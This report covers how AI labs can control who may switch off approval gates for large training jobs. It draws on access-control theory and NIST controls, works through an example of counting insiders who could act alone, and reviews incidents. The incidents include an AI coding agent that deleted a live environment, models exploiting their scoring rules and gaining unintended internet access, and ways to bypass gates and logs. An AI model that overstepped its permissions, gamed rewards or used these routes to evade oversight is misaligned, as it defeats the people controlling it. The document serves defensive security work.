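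Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why it is hard to say who has access to something. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a file, an auditor checks whether O'Hara has permission to read it, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may change them, and so on. In an AI lab, this chain might lead from the gate's rule to the cluster-admin role, then to the staff group that holds the role, and finally to the people who manage staff groups, who may never have used the scheduler.

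Anyone who can switch a gate off is counted, even if a log would record the change. Saltzer and Schroeder accept that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace prevention, as when a strong padlock on a flimsy cabinet forces a thief to leave visible damage. But they note that computer systems rarely use this approach, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records.

David Clark and David Wilson proposed a related rule in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security. In their model, users can change important business data only through certified procedures, and a person who certifies a procedure may not run it. So an engineer who certifies the program that records approvals could not also use it to approve jobs. A small lab where the same people maintain the gate and train models would break this rule regularly.

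A control can work well without meeting Clark and Wilson's rules. Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, describe a widely used commercial product that protects financial transactions and has a sensible policy, including separation of duty, but does not satisfy the rules. They also give an example of dynamic separation of duty, in which the restriction depends on what a person has already done. Under such a policy, an engineer could write changes to the gate and approve other people's changes, but could not approve their own. Reviews in a repository can work this way, so a lab can separate these duties without permanently dividing its engineers into authors and approvers.

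### Who could eventually gain a right

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave the O'Hara problem a mathematical form. It represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, rows or columns. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not already contain it.

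Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system. They showed that the commands can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Rows of the table stand for the cells of the machine's tape, and rights stand for the symbols on it. A particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach that state, so none can tell whether an arbitrary protection system will leak the right.

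Despite the proof, a lab may still be able to analyse its own cluster, since Harrison and colleagues stress that the problem may be solvable for a particular system. If no command can create new users or objects, an algorithm exists, though it may be too slow for a large system. They also gave an algorithm for systems where each command makes only one change to the table. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a faulty assumption in part of the analysis of these systems and gave a corrected proof. They also questioned whether the original definition of safety is meaningful, and proposed others they consider more intuitive.

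Some permission systems are much easier to analyse than others. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 for which the time needed to decide the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. A lab can therefore make the count easier by restricting how people pass rights on. Kubernetes, for example, normally stops users from granting permissions they lack. In Slurm, Operators can appoint more Operators, so any count goes out of date quickly.

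Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted users from the table before testing it. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe", because the owner of a file can always give access away. For an approval gate, this advice would remove the administrators, the very people the lab wants to know about. To find out whether an administrator can defeat the gate alone, the lab should keep that person in the table, remove everyone else, and check whether the administrator can still obtain a right that defeats it.

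### Dual authorization in NIST's catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security measures that many organizations use, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Release 5.1 lists dual authorization in several places, including for privileged commands, audit information and changes to a system. A lab could apply these three entries to its gate, so that no one person could run a privileged command, delete the log of that command or edit the gate's rule.

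myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces the entry on commands, which describes dual authorization as a way to reduce insider threats. Two authorized people must approve an action before the system carries it out. The entry advises organizations to consider rotating the duty, which makes lasting collusion harder. It also advises them to consider the risk of delay where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. A stalled queue of training jobs will rarely be such an emergency.

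The entry on system changes fits an approval gate more closely. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces the entry, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change to the selected components. Both must be able to judge whether the change correctly carries out what the organization approved, and both are accountable for the change. The managers who approve large jobs may not qualify, because many can't check a configuration file. But they know why the threshold exists, so a lab might want an engineer to check how a change works and a manager to check its purpose.

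Both entries leave a blank where the organization lists the commands or components that need two people. A lab could truthfully say it follows the entry on system changes while applying it to the submit script but not the accounting database. An auditor therefore needs to see the list of covered components as well as the claim.

The list should cover every system that can affect the gate. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, on separation of duties, warns that violations can span several systems, so organizations should consider all their systems together. For example, an engineer who needs a colleague's approval in the repository may also have root on the server that receives the files. Each system's permissions look reasonable to an auditor who examines them separately. The entry also advises that the people who administer access control should not administer the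 audit function.

### Defining the solo set

A person belongs to the solo set if they could make the gate stop working using only rights they already have or could give themselves. To test this, the lab lists the person's current rights, adds every right they could use these to give themselves without anyone else's agreement, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The person is in the solo set if any right on the final list lets them remove the rule, create an exemption, change the data the gate reads or start jobs that bypass it.

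The calculation ends because the list of rights is finite. If a person can create accounts, the lab should treat the rights of those accounts as the person's own. It should count each person once, however many accounts they have, and replace each powerful program with the people who can direct it.

The result is only as complete as the lab's list of routes. Before SchedMD fixed the flaw that let coordinators create Administrators, a careful calculation based on Slurm's documentation would have left the coordinators out. The result also goes out of date as people change jobs. A lab could report everyone who belonged to the solo set at any time during a quarter, which would include an engineer who had administrator rights for only one weekend.

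The lab can do the same calculation for groups by combining the rights of two or more people. The smallest group that can switch the gate off has one member if anyone is in the solo set, and at least two otherwise. A lab that says it has a two-person rule is claiming that the solo set is empty, which is a much stronger claim than that engineers normally ask a colleague for approval.

### What researchers have measured

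Published measurements of excess permissions mostly concern programs. *KubeCap* (2026) examined how open-source Kubernetes projects limit what their software can do. Linux divides the powers of root into capabilities, which a project can grant or withhold. A cautious project withholds all of them and adds back only those the program needs. Of 150 projects with containers, drawn from three datasets, 25.33% set capabilities explicitly and 19.33% withheld all of them by default.

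A program with unnecessary powers may give its users control of the machine it runs on. If such programs are common on a lab's cluster, more people may be able to get around the gate than are listed as its administrators. But the study examined published configuration files, and a lab may impose stricter rules when it installs the software.

*KubeFence* (2025) tested whether narrow roles stop harmful requests. The researchers recorded the normal activity of five Kubernetes operators, which are programs that manage other software, and wrote roles that gave each operator only the permissions it had needed. They then submitted malicious configurations. The roles blocked none of them, while the researchers' own tool, also called KubeFence, blocked them all.

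The comparison favours the tool because Kubernetes uses admission rules, not roles, to control what a request contains. The experiment still shows that tidy roles are weak evidence that few people could switch a gate off alone. Someone who is only allowed to create jobs may be able to create one with dangerous settings unless an admission rule forbids it.

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measures excess permissions in serverless applications, which run on servers that a cloud provider manages. None of these studies counts the people who can administer a scheduler. Their percentages can't be converted into a number of people, because one engineer may control hundreds of programs and one program may have dozens of maintainers.

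A study of labs would need each lab's staff groups, server logins, emergency roles and repository settings, which outsiders normally can't see. Labs that follow NIST's catalogue should already have much of this information, since the catalogue includes reviews of users' privileges and logs of privileged functions. A lab could publish the number of people who could switch a gate off without revealing names or technical details.

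### A worked example

A lab's official count of the people who could switch off its approval gate can be far too low. Suppose a lab has 12 people with standing cluster-admin rights, and its managers believe that only these 12 could switch off the gate. The lab also has 30 on-call engineers, including all 12 administrators, who can each activate emergency access without anyone's approval.

Eight people have root on the control-plane servers, and five of them are on call. Six people administer the login system or the cloud account, and none of them is on call. Four repository administrators can merge a change alone, and two of them are on call. Nobody belongs to more than one of these three groups.

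| Group | Members | Already counted | Added to the solo set |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineers with emergency access | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Standing cluster administrators | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| People with root on the control-plane servers | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Identity and cloud-account administrators | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Repository administrators who can merge alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 19 | 41 |

The solo set has 30 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 41 members, more than three times the official figure. Adding up the five lists would give 60, because 19 entries repeat people already counted. The lab therefore has to match names across systems to count each person once.

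If the lab responded by ending standing administration, the solo set would not change, because all 12 administrators could still activate emergency access. The lab could announce that it has no standing administrators, but 41 people could still switch off the gate alone. Ending standing administration is common security advice, and it would reduce the damage from a stolen password or a careless command.

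If the lab also requires a second person to approve emergency access, the number of people who could switch the gate off alone falls to 18: the eight people with root, the six identity and cloud-account administrators and the four repository administrators. Seven of the 18 are on-call engineers, who still count because they have another way to act alone.

The two reforms work much better together. If the lab required a second person for emergency access but left standing administration in place, between 23 and 30 people could still act alone. At most seven of the 12 administrators also have root or can merge alone, so the administrators would add between five and 12 people to the 18.

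Ending solo merges would remove the four repository administrators and leave 14 people who have root on the control-plane servers or administer the login system or the cloud account. A lab that had made all three reforms would probably consider its controls strict, but its solo set would still be larger than the 12 people it originally thought it had.

The lab could separately count the people who could switch off the gate and also remove the evidence. If it keeps the Kubernetes audit log on the control-plane servers, this count includes at least the eight people with root there. Moving the log to a service that other people run might take those eight off this count, although each of them could still switch off the gate alone.

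### Identity and cloud-account administrators

Identity administrators manage employees' logins and group memberships. At many companies they work in a general IT department and have no role on the cluster. But if the cluster gives cluster-admin rights to a staff group, anyone who can edit that group can add a new administrator. Someone with permission to reset a colleague's login may also be able to sign in as that colleague.

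These routes leave most of their evidence in the login system, whose log should show the group change or login reset. The Kubernetes audit log will show what looks like a normal request from an authorized user. An investigator who had only the Kubernetes log might blame the colleague whose account the administrator used.

Identity administrators can also defeat a two-person rule. The software checks that the two approvals come from different accounts, and a person who controls the login system may be able to use both. Anderson states this limit of the reference monitor, which assumes that the system always identifies every user correctly. If the invented lab required two people for every use of root, the solo set would fall from 14 to six, and it might stay there however many approvals the lab added.

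To remove them, the lab has to protect the approvers' identities separately. It could require two people for any change to the group of approvers or to an approver's login. It could also give approvers hardware keys registered by a different team, so that resetting a password would not be enough to approve a request. Finally, it could make new approvers wait a day before they can act and alert their colleagues, who would then have time to notice an unexpected name.

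If a lab rents its machines, the administrators of its cloud account can often give themselves access to the cluster or replace the machines it runs on. They may also be able to rent more machines outside the cluster, where there is no approval gate. The rental would normally appear in the provider's activity log and on the bill. Renting 4,000 GPUs unnoticed would be difficult, because capacity is scarce and providers limit how much each customer can use. Someone who moved existing machines out of the cluster would leave less of a trace in the lab's financial records.

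The lab could reduce this group by putting its training machines in a separate cloud account with few administrators. At most providers, though, a customer's accounts belong to a larger organization, whose administrators can override each account's settings. Moving the machines therefore helps only if the lab also restricts those administrators.

### Staff at the cloud provider

The 41 people in the example all work for the lab. If a cloud provider runs the control plane, some of the provider's engineers probably have root on those servers or can get it. The lab usually can't count them or see which of them can act alone. An accurate report would therefore give the solo set as 41 plus an unknown number of provider staff.

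Anderson warned early on that if a manufacturer maintains the operating system, the customer can't guarantee that nobody has inserted a hidden "trap door" into it. The panel wanted cleared staff to write the security software in a secure environment. Few AI labs could do this for a whole cloud platform, so most have to rely on the provider's controls and on contracts.

Provider staff are probably less likely than the lab's own engineers to misuse this access for a training job. Most don't know the gate exists, and they have no use for the trained model. The risk is greater if someone at the lab persuades them to help. For example, a cloud-account administrator might ask the provider's support team to repair a "broken" rule, and the support engineer would have no reason to suspect the rule was working as intended.

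A lab can ask its provider how many of the provider's employees could change the control plane on their own, whether a second employee must approve access, and whether the lab receives a record of that access. NIST's entry for privileged access by people outside the organization gives the lab a recognized basis for these requests. The lab could also name the people who may ask support staff to change the gate and require two of them to confirm each request.

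Even if the lab ran its own data centre, equipment makers and maintenance contractors might still have access to the machines. But the lab would control the login lists and could include these outsiders in its count.

### Why the pairs must be independent

Once no one can switch off the gate alone, the lab has to consider which pairs could. If the 30 on-call engineers can approve each other's requests, they form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 such pairs. Many of these engineers work together every day and report to the same manager.

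Now suppose that only ten members of a separate security team can approve the engineers' requests. There are then 30 × 10 = 300 possible pairs, about a third fewer. More importantly, the two people in every pair are on different teams, so an engineer would have to persuade someone with different colleagues and priorities, and probably a different manager.

The engineers must also lose the right to approve each other. If the lab only adds the ten security staff to the existing approvers, the original 435 pairs remain and the new arrangement adds 300, making 735. The lab could describe this as involving the security team in approvals, even though it would make collusion easier.

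The number of possible accomplices for each engineer matters more than the total number of pairs. Suppose each approver has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a given request, independently of the others. An engineer who could ask 29 colleagues one after another would have about a 25% chance of finding one who accepts (1 − 0.99²⁹). With ten approvers, the chance would be just under 10%. If the system chose one approver at random and did not let the engineer ask anyone else, the chance would be 1% with either number of approvers.

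Choosing approvers at random takes little effort and would prevent an engineer from always going to the most lenient colleague. It also fits myctrl.tools' wording of the NIST entry, which suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion. It could cause delays if the chosen approver is asleep, so the system could choose only among people on duty and pass the request to another if the first does not answer. A refusal should be final, or at least visible to the next approver.

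The 1% figure also depends on the approvers judging independently, which is less plausible within a team. Colleagues share the same view of which rules are a nuisance and hear the same explanation of why a job is urgent, so if one accepts a bad reason, the others probably will too. Approvers from another team are more likely to ask for the explanation again, but they may understand the technical change less well.

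### Managers who can direct both people

A manager with no rights on the cluster may still be able to get two people to switch off the gate. If one head of infrastructure supervises all 30 engineers, they can instruct any of the 435 possible pairs. The solo set is based on permissions, so it does not include this manager. A lab should list such managers separately.

To do this, the lab can find the lowest-ranking manager who supervises both members of each pair. For two engineers on the same team, this is their team leader. For an engineer and a security approver, it may be the chief technology officer or the chief executive. Moving approval to a separate team therefore leaves fewer managers who could direct both people, but there will always be at least one if everyone works for the same company.

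An instruction is a weaker form of control than a permission, because both employees can refuse and both will know what happened. But, as with emergency requests, they may not feel able to refuse someone senior, or may not recognize that the request is improper.

Senior managers can also replace an approver who refuses, or ask the identity administrators to add a more cooperative one. Requiring new approvers to wait before acting would slow this down. The lab could also notify its board of directors whenever the list of approvers changes, since the board does not report to the chief executive.

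If a gate is meant to restrain the chief executive, the kind of insider Forethought worries about most, two employees are not independent approvers, even if they work on different teams. At least one approval would have to come from someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a director or an outside auditor. That person would need enough technical help to understand the request, and whoever provides it shouldn't report to the chief executive either.

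## Incidents in which settings were changed without adequate control

A lab can tell from its permissions who could change a setting alone, but not how often people do so or how soon their colleagues notice. The evidence on those points comes from a few public incidents at AI companies, a cloud provider and a research agency. The settings at issue included a chatbot's instructions, the code of a training project and the permissions of a cloud role. No public account of these incidents describes anyone switching off an approval gate for large jobs, but they are still relevant to such gates because in each one someone could change an important system without an effective check by a second person.

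### Review that an employee could skip

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI twice had to reverse changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's question.

In February an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the employee had done so "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee needed only the ability to put a new prompt into the live chatbot. X users discovered the instruction because xAI let them read Grok's prompt, and Babuschkin said the company removed it as soon as they pointed it out. It is unclear how long the instruction had been live.

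It is also unclear whether xAI required a review at the time. Babuschkin wished the employee had talked to him first, so checking with him sounds more like a custom than a rule enforced by software. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could change the prompt without review. Another user replied that they could not and accused Babuschkin of damage control, according to VentureBeat.

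The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This time xAI had a code review process for prompts, but its statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, called the change unauthorized and acknowledged that someone had circumvented that process. The company announced on 15 May that it had reversed the change (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025), so the altered prompt was live for less than two days.

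xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but did not explain how the employee had got around the existing ones. Without knowing the route, outsiders can't tell whether xAI needed stricter rules in its repository or had to remove direct access to the live prompt.

xAI also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can comment on changes. This helps outsiders notice a bad change after it happens, although a published file doesn't prove that the live chatbot uses the same text. Publication also doesn't show what a past change affected. When Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, xAI did not at first clarify whether the change of 14 May was responsible (The Decoder, 2025).

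Grok's users caught the February change by reading the prompt, and anyone on X could see the odd answers in May. By contrast, if an engineer at a lab raised the job scheduler's approval threshold, people outside the lab would see nothing unusual, and most people inside would notice only a shorter queue.

### Misuse of legitimate access to a cluster

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of a model. It alleged in an internal memo of 5 November that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that he had significantly disrupted a research project. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million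 in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, cites a local newspaper report that the intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigations. No judgment appears to be public, so ByteDance's account remains an allegation.

The company has not explained which permissions the intern used or whether anyone had to review changes to the code. The memo mentioned code manipulation and unauthorized modifications, according to Mo and Goh (2024). The affected project belonged to the intern's own team, so he probably had legitimate access to at least part of it. An industry source quoted by Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* criticized the company for lacking "permission isolation", which means confining people to the systems and data they need. The source is an outsider, but the criticism fits the allegation that an intern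 could disrupt work that was not his own.

ByteDance has not said how it found the tampering. According to the dates in the memo, one to three months passed between the first tampering and the dismissal. Sabotaged training code can look like an ordinary programming error, which may have delayed discovery.

The scale of the damage is disputed. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 H100 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said its commercial projects, online operations and large language models were unaffected. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that the company also denied damage of more than $10 million. ByteDance published no estimate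 of its own, though its November notice described a significant waste of resources.

ByteDance's $1.1 million claim does not establish how many GPUs were affected or for how long. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that sum would pay for 550,000 GPU-hours, which could be 8,000 GPUs for about three days or 500 GPUs for about six weeks. It is also the amount ByteDance asked a court to award, which may differ from what it lost.

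ByteDance's known responses were disciplinary and legal. It informed the intern's university and two industry associations, and sued him. It has not announced any change to its permissions or code review.

An older case from Australia is better documented because it ended in a conviction, and it is closer to running an unapproved job. CSIRO, the national science agency, hired a contractor in January 2018 to work on data archiving and software support. He used his access to mine cryptocurrency on the agency's supercomputers, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). He pleaded guilty to unauthorized modification of data to cause impairment, and in September 2020 a court sentenced him to 15 months, which he could serve in the community.

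An IT contractor at CSIRO had permission to use its machines for his work, but not to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. He ran 2,903 scripts on two clusters over a little more than a month, according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*. The mining earned him 9,422 Australian dollars and cost CSIRO 76,668. The agency detected a serious impairment of its systems and called the police. It is not publicly known whether CSIRO changed its access rules afterwards.

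CSIRO noticed because the mining slowed its computers for other users. A large training job on otherwise idle machines might not slow anyone down, so a lab couldn't rely on complaints to reveal it. The number of scripts also suggests that an approval gate based only on the size of each job may miss heavy use made up of many small jobs, so a lab would also want to track each person's total use.

### A role with more permissions than expected

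In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS tool that shows customers their cloud spending, failed in one of the company's regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon attributes the disruption to user error and a misconfigured role, calls it brief, and says no customers contacted the company about it.

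Amazon and the newspaper disagree about how much the AI tool was to blame, but their accounts of the permissions are easier to reconcile. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineer did not need the second person's approval that such a change would normally require. On either account, one engineer could change a live system alone, which the company had not intended. A count of the people who could make such a change alone would have missed this engineer if it relied on the permissions Amazon meant to grant.

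The outage revealed the misconfigured role, much as OpenAI's outage in December 2024 revealed a weakness in its emergency access. Amazon has not said how long the role had been too broad. If the engineer had used it only for harmless changes, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

Amazon points out that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. This protects an engineer from surprises, but the person using the tool is normally the one who authorizes the action, so the authorization does not replace a second person's review. The same applies to an agent that can edit a scheduler's settings.

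AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers, and trained its staff. It has not said publicly whether a colleague approves each action or only the start of a session.

Amazon tightened review in its retail business too. Its shopping website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that lasted six hours. Internal documents linked a series of incidents to changes that engineers made with AI's help, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code had not caused it. NDTV reported that the company then announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. An auditor would want to know which rules applied after the 90 days ended.

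According to rud.is (2026), a blog that discusses Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, AI agents deleted jobs on a lab's sensitive cluster while working for an employee whose AI use was not logged.

### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's problems with its training environments show that settings can stay wrong for a long time even when both software and people review them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. An environment consists of the tasks and their scoring rules. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning from affecting the reward, because a model could otherwise learn to hide its real reasoning.

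Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that several misconfigurations caused some runs to train on the chain of thought. There is no suggestion of sabotage. Staff had ordinary permission to build and edit environments, and the company attributes other faults it found at the same time to messy code that had accumulated over the years. Software reviewed every environment before and during training, and a person had to decide how to handle each warning. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than this system could check them.

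Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that an error led Anthropic to train against the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples. Redwood considers the repetition a sign that Anthropic's processes were inadequate, but adds that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its safety case and that these errors may not be typical of its safety work.

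Redwood argues that a person who checked 100 random samples would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that none of the 100 contains the fault is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would find an error that affects 0.01% of samples only about 1% of the time. Approval gate failures can be as rare as the smaller error. A random check would usually miss one unapproved job among 10,000, so an auditor should compare every large job with the approvals.

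Redwood also assumes that the person checking knows to look for exposed reasoning. It speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure they all avoided this mistake. A lab could have a similar problem if several teams each maintained part of its gate and none checked that the parts worked together.

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, made rewards and environments follow an agreed specification, and asked their owners to test and repair them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to scoring rules a model could exploit. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

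A freeze like this can reveal old mistakes that reviews of new changes would miss. A lab could do the same with its scheduler by suspending changes for a week and asking someone to justify every exemption from the gate. Any exemption that nobody could justify would lapse.

Anthropic found cases in which human reviewers had dismissed correct software warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. It has not published how often this happened. In August 2026 it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, and it expected to work with the environments' owners to make the warnings more accurate.

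These reviewers had to judge whether a working configuration would do harm, as someone reviewing a higher approval threshold would, and they had a specific warning to help them. An engineer who receives many false alarms about a gate might start dismissing them quickly, so a lab may want a second person to confirm the dismissal of any warning about the gate.

The April freeze did not guarantee that the chain of thought stayed out of all later training. Webull reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the chain of thought entered training in at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with a target of below 0.1%. It is unclear how much of that training took place before the freeze.

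Anthropic can sometimes undo the effects of a bad training setting. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was exploiting its scoring rules, and resumed from an earlier saved version. A lab may not be able to undo an unapproved job this way, because whoever ran it may have copied the resulting model elsewhere.

### How the incidents came to light

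The incidents differ most in how their organizations discovered them, as the table shows.

| Incident | Right used | Was review required? | How did the organization find out? | How long did it take? | What did the organization change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | Ability to change the live prompt | Unclear | Users read the prompt | Unclear | Removed the instruction |
| xAI, May 2025 | Ability to change the live prompt | Yes, but someone circumvented it | Not stated; the odd answers were public | Less than two days until reversal | Published its prompts and promised more checks |
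| ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | Probably access to the team's training code | Not public | Not public | One to three months until dismissal | No technical change announced |
| CSIRO, 2018 | A contractor's normal access | Not public; the use was unauthorized | Its computers slowed down | Just over a month of mining | Not public |
| AWS, December 2025 | A role with excessive permissions | Normally, according to the *Financial Times* | A service failed | 13 hours of disruption, according to the *Financial Times* | Mandatory peer review for production access |
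| Anthropic, up to April 2026 | Ability to build and edit training environments | Yes, by software and people | Its own investigation | Long enough to affect three models | A month-long freeze, a new specification and certification |

Companies do not always disclose the incidents they discover. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made no public statement until October, after a report had circulated on the messaging service WeChat, according to TechNode (2024). Amazon published its account of the December disruption in February 2026, in response to the *Financial Times*. Without the leaks, outsiders might never have learned of either event. In its account of its training environments, Anthropic took the unusual step of volunteering details of a problem that outsiders could hardly have detected.

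Public cases can't show how often people change important settings without adequate control, because labs may not detect or disclose every change. For example, if labs detected half of these changes and disclosed a fifth of those, only one in ten would become public. The proportion is probably lower for approval gates than for other settings, because switching one off doesn't necessarily interrupt a service or produce anything outsiders can see.

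In July 2026 Anthropic learned that its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests, because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment. The company discovered this through an investigation it began only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's critical commentary on the company's August report, says the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

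## What AI developers have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of their internal security, mostly to explain how they keep outsiders from stealing their models. Neither company says in these accounts how many people can change its job scheduler or whether a second person has to approve a change.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first in a series due every three to six months. The second, published in August, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. The rud.is blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and thezvi both describe its contents in detail. OpenAI wrote its much shorter *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

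| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access | Fewer accounts have it on systems that hold model weights or customer data; no figures | Only authorized staff can reach unreleased models' parameters, with regular reviews; scheduler not mentioned | Not checked |
| Dual authorization | A second employee approves access to weights and "other sensitive resources"; scheduler not mentioned | Multi-party approval for unreleased weights; scheduler not mentioned | Not checked |
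| Review of infrastructure changes | Automated review before merging; approval by a second person not stated | Not stated | Not checked |
| Emergency access | Not stated | Promised after the December 2024 outage; terms not stated | Not checked |
| Logging | Central security logs with automated alerts; scheduler changes not mentioned | Detailed logs of access to unreleased weights; scheduler changes not mentioned | Not checked |
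| Number of privileged people | Not stated | Not stated | Not checked |

"Not checked" means that the comparison leaves out those companies' own documents, so it doesn't imply that they disclose less. Google's descriptions of Borg are more specific than anything in the two middle columns, because they explain when an engineer may act alone. But they date from 2024 and cover Google's production systems, so they don't show which rules apply to training jobs at Google DeepMind.

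The entries on logging include little about whether a log would keep working after the change it is meant to record. According to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran all traffic from its human feedback vendors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards only because it had kept transcripts, and it found nothing concerning. A lab could check its approval gate for the same fault by looking for any single setting that disables both the gate and its log.

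### Protecting weights and protecting the scheduler

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Most of the controls that Anthropic and OpenAI describe are meant to prevent copying, and several would not stop an unapproved training job. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems and restricts where staff can store weights, but a training job can run without moving any files out of the cluster.

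In its February report, Anthropic says that privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and that its systems reject operations on sensitive resources from unapproved networks. These controls might cover the scheduler as well. If the scheduler's administrators use such accounts, their credentials would be less useful to a thief. An administrator working normally from an approved laptop would still pass both checks.

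The most relevant control is Anthropic's requirement that a second employee approve requests for access to weights and "other sensitive resources". Anthropic doesn't list those resources, and it redacted part of the description for public safety. If the scheduler is among them, the second employee still approves only access to it, whereas Google's engineers prefer to approve individual commands.

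OpenAI lists multi-party approval, multi-factor authentication and detailed logging among its controls on access to unreleased weights. Its list of security measures doesn't mention the scheduler, but OpenAI describes the list as non-exhaustive, so the omission is weak evidence that changes to the scheduler don't require multi-party approval. Outsiders also can't assume that the rule for weights covers the scheduler.

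Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The reduction was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work. Most had done so by early summer.

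The reduction probably affected some people who could change the scheduler, because the machines in a training cluster hold weights while a model trains. It may not have affected those who could change it through the repository that holds its settings, the login system or the state store, which need not contain any weights. Anthropic gives no figures from before or after the reduction, and doesn't say whether the people who lost standing access can now activate it by themselves, which would keep them in the solo set.

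### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

Anthropic secures its more capable models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is meant to protect their weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It is not meant to protect against sophisticated insiders, or against state attackers who can develop new methods of intrusion.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. This would normally include cluster administrators and on-call engineers with emergency access to the training machines. Anthropic therefore does not claim that ASL-3 would stop the employees who are best placed to change the scheduler.

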